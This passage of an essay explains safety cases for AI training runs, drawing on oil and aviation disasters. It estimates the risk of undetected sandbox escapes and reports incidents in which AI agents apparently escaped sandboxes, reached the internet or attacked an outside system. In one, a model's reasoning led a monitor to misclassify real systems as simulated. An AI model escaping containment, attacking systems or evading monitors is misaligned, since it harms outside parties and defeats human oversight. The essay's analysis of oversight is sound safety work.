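In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures kill people. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. The paper defines a safety case by whether a system is safe to deploy, but OpenAI's proposal would apply the method earlier, during training. The earlier timing matters because the model responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never going to be deployed.

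A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will attack an outside system. One supporting claim could be that agents are unlikely to escape the sandbox, with the results of attempted escapes as evidence. Another could be that monitors would stop an agent that did escape, with replays of past incidents as evidence. If the chance of an escape is 5% per run and the monitor misses one escape in ten, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5% per run. Over 100 such runs, the chance of at least one undetected escape is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, so a risk that sounds low for a single run may still be too high.

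The multiplication also assumes that escapes are no harder to detect than the misconduct used to test the monitor, but Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. One of its new monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 records, would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. If the reasoning that leads agents to escape also causes a monitor to miss half of the real escapes, the risk per run rises to 2.5%. To make a good safety case, a developer would have to look for such links between safeguards.

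OpenAI's proposal supports the conceptual version of the built-in view, since it would treat a training run as unfinished engineering until someone could show it was safe. But it also implies that safety was not already part of development in this sense. If it had been, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing, for its July tests, why agents with a history of reaching the internet could safely continue. Customers and courts hadn't made the company do that, so the proposal would require it by rule instead of relying on their pressure.

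How well the rule works would depend on who can reject a safety case. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. If the same people judged the safety cases, those who wanted a run to continue could approve the argument for continuing it. Nancy Leveson has made a related criticism of safety cases, that people asked to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

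The British military learned this from an aircraft called the Nimrod. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had completed a safety case for the type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.
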